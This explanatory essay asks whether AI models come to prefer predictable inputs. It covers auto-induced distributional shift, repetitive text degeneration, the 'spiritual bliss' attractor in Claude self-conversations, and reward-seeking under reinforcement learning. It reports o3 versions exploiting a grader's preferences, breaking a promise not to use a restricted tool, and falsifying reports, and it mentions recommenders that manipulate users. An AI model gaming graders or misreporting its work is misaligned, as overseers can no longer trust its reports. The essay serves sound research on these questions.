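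*Predictive Minds* offers no experiment, and the last step of its argument is the weakest, because a model that learns from the replies to its own outputs could develop a drive towards predictability but need not. Suppose a chatbot learns continuously from users' replies, and a reply has 100 bits of surprisal after an open question but 1 bit after a yes-or-no question. If training only improves the chatbot's predictions of the replies, it will get better at predicting both kinds but won't learn to ask yes-or-no questions. It will learn that only if training also rewards it for asking questions that bring low-surprisal replies.

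The slowest route has a further obstacle, which is that rivals would share the benefit. If one company's model filled the web with predictable text, every company that trained on the web would get a lower loss. A selection process that compares models trained on the same data would therefore not favor the first model for having made the data easier to predict.

### Incentives that a learner ignores

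*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, investigates when a learner starts to exploit its effect on its own inputs. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own predictions or behaviour. The standard example is a recommendation system scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by learning what its users like, but also by driving away unpredictable users or changing people's tastes until they are easier to guess. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such shifts *hidden* when the learner does not act on it.

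They tested this with a small environment in which one action lowers the learner's present reward but raises its reward at the next step. With invented numbers, the action might subtract 1 from the present reward and add 3 to the next. A learner meant to maximize only its present reward should never take it. The researchers then added a form of *meta-learning*, an outer process that trains several learners side by side and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. A learner that always takes the action averages 2 per step and one that never does averages 0, so the outer process copies the first, even though no individual learner was supposed to act for the sake of later reward.

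Meta-learning sometimes revealed the hidden incentive in these tests, as did Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method. In a simulated recommendation system, strong meta-learners performed better partly by changing the users. Krueger and colleagues found that the learners passed the tests when they were moved between several copies of the environment, so that each inherited inputs shaped by another learner.

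These were simple learners in toy worlds, but the result applies to any developer who tries many versions of a system and keeps those with the best scores. Choosing among versions this way can reward a side effect that the training of each version ignores. For language models, this would require scoring each version on inputs it had influenced, such as its users' replies. If developers compare the versions on the same fixed text, the selection doesn't reward that influence.

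### Repetitive text

Language models can fall into repetition that looks like a drift toward rest. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that models produced bland or incoherent text, or got stuck in repetitive loops, when text was generated by searching for the most probable continuation. The simplest such method, *greedy decoding*, always takes the most probable next token. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that, under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

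A bent coin shows why the most probable text can be so unlike ordinary text. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the single most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that run has a probability of only about 0.00003, so nearly every real run contains some tails. A program that always chose the most probable run would print only heads, even if its model of the coin were accurate.

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy, *nucleus sampling*, draws the next token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold, such as 90%. The text becomes much more varied even though the model's weights stay the same, so the loops probably came from the engineer's choice of a decoding rule that maximizes probability, rather than from a preference in the model.

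The decoding rule doesn't fully explain the repetition. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* also found that models predicted repeated tokens too often when continuing human text one token at a time, and that nucleus sampling could produce repetition at some settings. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) lists several competing explanations, including the training objective, too much similarity between the model's internal representations of different tokens, and self-reinforcement, in which each repetition makes another more probable. The paper itself investigates repetitive training data as the cause.

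Self-reinforcement is the closest of these to a dark room, since the model's own output makes its next input easier to predict. But a model can keep repeating a pattern without preferring repetition. Human text that has repeated itself three times often does so again, so copying the pattern is usually a good prediction. Repetition is now much less noticeable in ordinary use, although Qwen3's developers still warned users in 2025 that greedy decoding could cause it to continue endlessly. Rewarding a model for low entropy, as in the experiments on certainty, brings the repetition back.

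### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given an open-ended instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of these conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic themes. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached topics such as cosmic unity, and they often included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. One exchange ended with one copy writing "Silence" in brackets and the other answering "Perfect stillness".

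In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific, sometimes harmful, task or role.

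A Nirvana principle could explain these exchanges, but several other explanations fit at least as well. It would fit the partly Buddhist words and the way the messages shrink towards nothing. Each copy's messages are also the other's input, so by exchanging silence, the two copies would make their inputs almost perfectly predictable.

#### A small bias, repeated

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the conversations to a game in which an image model copies a picture, then copies the copy, and so on. A slight bias in each copy adds up until the last picture is a caricature. If Claude leans slightly towards spiritual warmth, two instances of Claude talking to each other could exaggerate that leaning in the same way. If each message were 10% more spiritual than the one before, the tone would be about twice as spiritual after 7 messages and more than 17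 times as spiritual after 30.

This agrees with another of Anthropic's findings. When the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked, they typically did so after about seven turns. They had discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks, but hadn't reached the emoji or the silence. If silence were what attracted them, they left well before getting much of it. (One could object that ending the conversation is the quietest option of all, as it was for the agents that stopped to avoid a penalty. But in those cases a designer had set a penalty, and here there was none.)

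Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, also illustrates how feedback can magnify small accidents. After each answer, a small Qwen model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what to reward, and was then trained on that reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order. Some runs ended in talk of bliss or love for the universe, others in political loyalty, hyphenated nonsense or praise for the model's own "complete and well-structured draft". Zhong calls it a toy project. Still, the runs diverged rather than settling into one quiet state, even though the model was free to set its own reward.

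#### What later models do

Anthropic repeated the self-conversations with later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises the figures from its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again based on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model:

| Claude model | How conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Single emoji | about 65% |
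| Opus 4.6 | Single emoji | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Single emoji | 66% |
| Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end | 55% |

Models from the 4.5 generation onwards showed no bliss, but they still sent near-empty messages. A spiritual bias could therefore explain the topic, but not why the messages shrank. They may shrink because the experiment forces both copies to keep replying after they have run out of things to say, just as people who can't hang up the phone end up exchanging "bye" and "okay, bye". Mythos Preview's conversations support this explanation, since they stayed coherent while the two copies discussed the pressure to finish and their inability to do so.

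In a simpler test, a user sent Claude models only the word "hi" over and over. This input was about as predictable as possible, and a model could have replied just as monotonously. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did something like this, announcing that it would stop responding and then sending "[No response]". Opus 4 offered a fun fact for each number as the count of greetings rose, Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies, and Mythos Preview often told long stories that continued over dozens of turns. The Mythos Preview results, the only ones from large-scale tests, suggest that predictable input doesn't by itself lead a model to produce predictable text.

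#### Doing nothing as an option

The Opus 4 system card also describes an experiment in which the model could choose to do nothing. Researchers offered it pairs of tasks, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and ranked all the tasks by how often it chose them. The options included "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". In this ranking, 87.2% of harmful tasks fell below these options, compared with only 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. Of the positive and ambiguous tasks combined, 90% ranked above doing nothing.

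Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks, but later models preferred harder ones. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, that model preferred difficulty and agency more strongly than any model tested before it. *Fable and Mythos*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that its successor, Mythos 5, had the strongest preference so far for difficult, generative and beneficial tasks.

These choices count against a general preference for inactivity. They are weaker evidence about predictability, because a hard task such as a long proof can have more predictable inputs than an easy one such as small talk. Developers also train these models to be helpful, which should make them prefer a useful task to no task.

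### What reinforcement learning selects for

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model good at tasks, and at this stage its actions earn reward. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences about code, which suggests that such training can strengthen a model's tendency to do what its grader rewards. When one late model in the study was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, it reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

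The researchers found the same pattern in behaviour that matters more than coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. They again trained two copies on opposite documents, this time about whether the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task by any means. This belief had a small effect on the early version of o3 and a large effect on the late version. A second test, on falsifying reports, had the same result.

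Højmark and colleagues checked that their method measures what it should by applying it to a model that another group had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. The gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the unmodified model to 86 in the trained one. It rose far less in a second model that had learned this behaviour only weakly.

The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results could both be right, since the effect may depend on the amount and variety of training.

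Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy mathematical model to reach the hypothesis that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely. Suppose each kind of task gets 100 rounds of practice. A trick that works on only one kind gets 100 rounds, however many other kinds there are. Working out what the grader rewards could gain from up to 1,000 rounds if there are 10 kinds of task, and up to 50,000 if there are 500.

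In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training was varied enough. This assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average, and that the skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The argument therefore explains why general habits spread, but not which ones a model will acquire.

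By the same reasoning, a habit of seeking predictable inputs would spread if it raised reward on many different tasks, and to some extent it might. A programming agent that tests its code in a clean, standard environment gets less surprising results and probably makes fewer mistakes. But in that case, training favours predictability as a means of finishing the work. An agent that sought out a predictable environment and left the work undone would lose the reward, so training would make that behaviour rarer.

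The evidence on reward-seeking therefore suggests that whether a model avoids low stimulation depends on which behavior is rewarded. Developers mostly reward models for finishing tasks, which requires reading unfamiliar files and dealing with unexpected errors. If a grader rewarded empty messages, a model that sought reward would send them.

A reward-seeking model might also stop once it had enough reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses reward-seeking as its main example of an unintended motive that developers could satisfy with few resources, in exchange for safe behaviour. If a model had no use for further reward after receiving the maximum, it would resemble the agent that stops eating at its setpoint. It would stop because it had enough reward, whether or not its surroundings were predictable.

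### A test of the preference itself

None of these experiments measures whether a model gives up task reward to get more predictable inputs. To find out, researchers could give a model a long series of tasks and let it fetch the material for each from either of two sources. Both sources would contain the same useful facts, but one would surround them with the same wording every time and the other with varied, harmless text. Researchers could use the model's own probabilities to calculate how much more surprisal the varied source produced.

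The researchers would then offer extra points for using the varied source and raise this bonus until the model switched to it. If the varied source adds 30 bits of surprisal per task and the model switches once the bonus reaches 0.6 points, it had been giving up to 0.02 points for each bit it avoided. A model that switches at the smallest bonus uses predictability only to break ties. A model that chose the varied source with no bonus would prefer less predictable inputs.

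Predictable text is also easier to read, so a model might choose it to avoid mistakes and earn more reward. The researchers would have to check that the model solved the tasks equally well from both sources. They should also swap the sources' names and positions, as with the doors of the three rooms, in case the model had only learned to pick the first. It would help to train another copy with an explicit penalty for surprising inputs and confirm that the test detects its preference, as Højmark and colleagues did when they checked their method on a model known to exploit graders.

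A version for the paired Claude models could be simpler, with a button for each copy that brings in a new topic from outside. If the copies pressed it once their messages had shrunk to single emoji, they had probably just run out of things to say. If they didn't press it even when doing so earned a reward, that would be much better evidence of a preference for quiet than anything in the existing transcripts.
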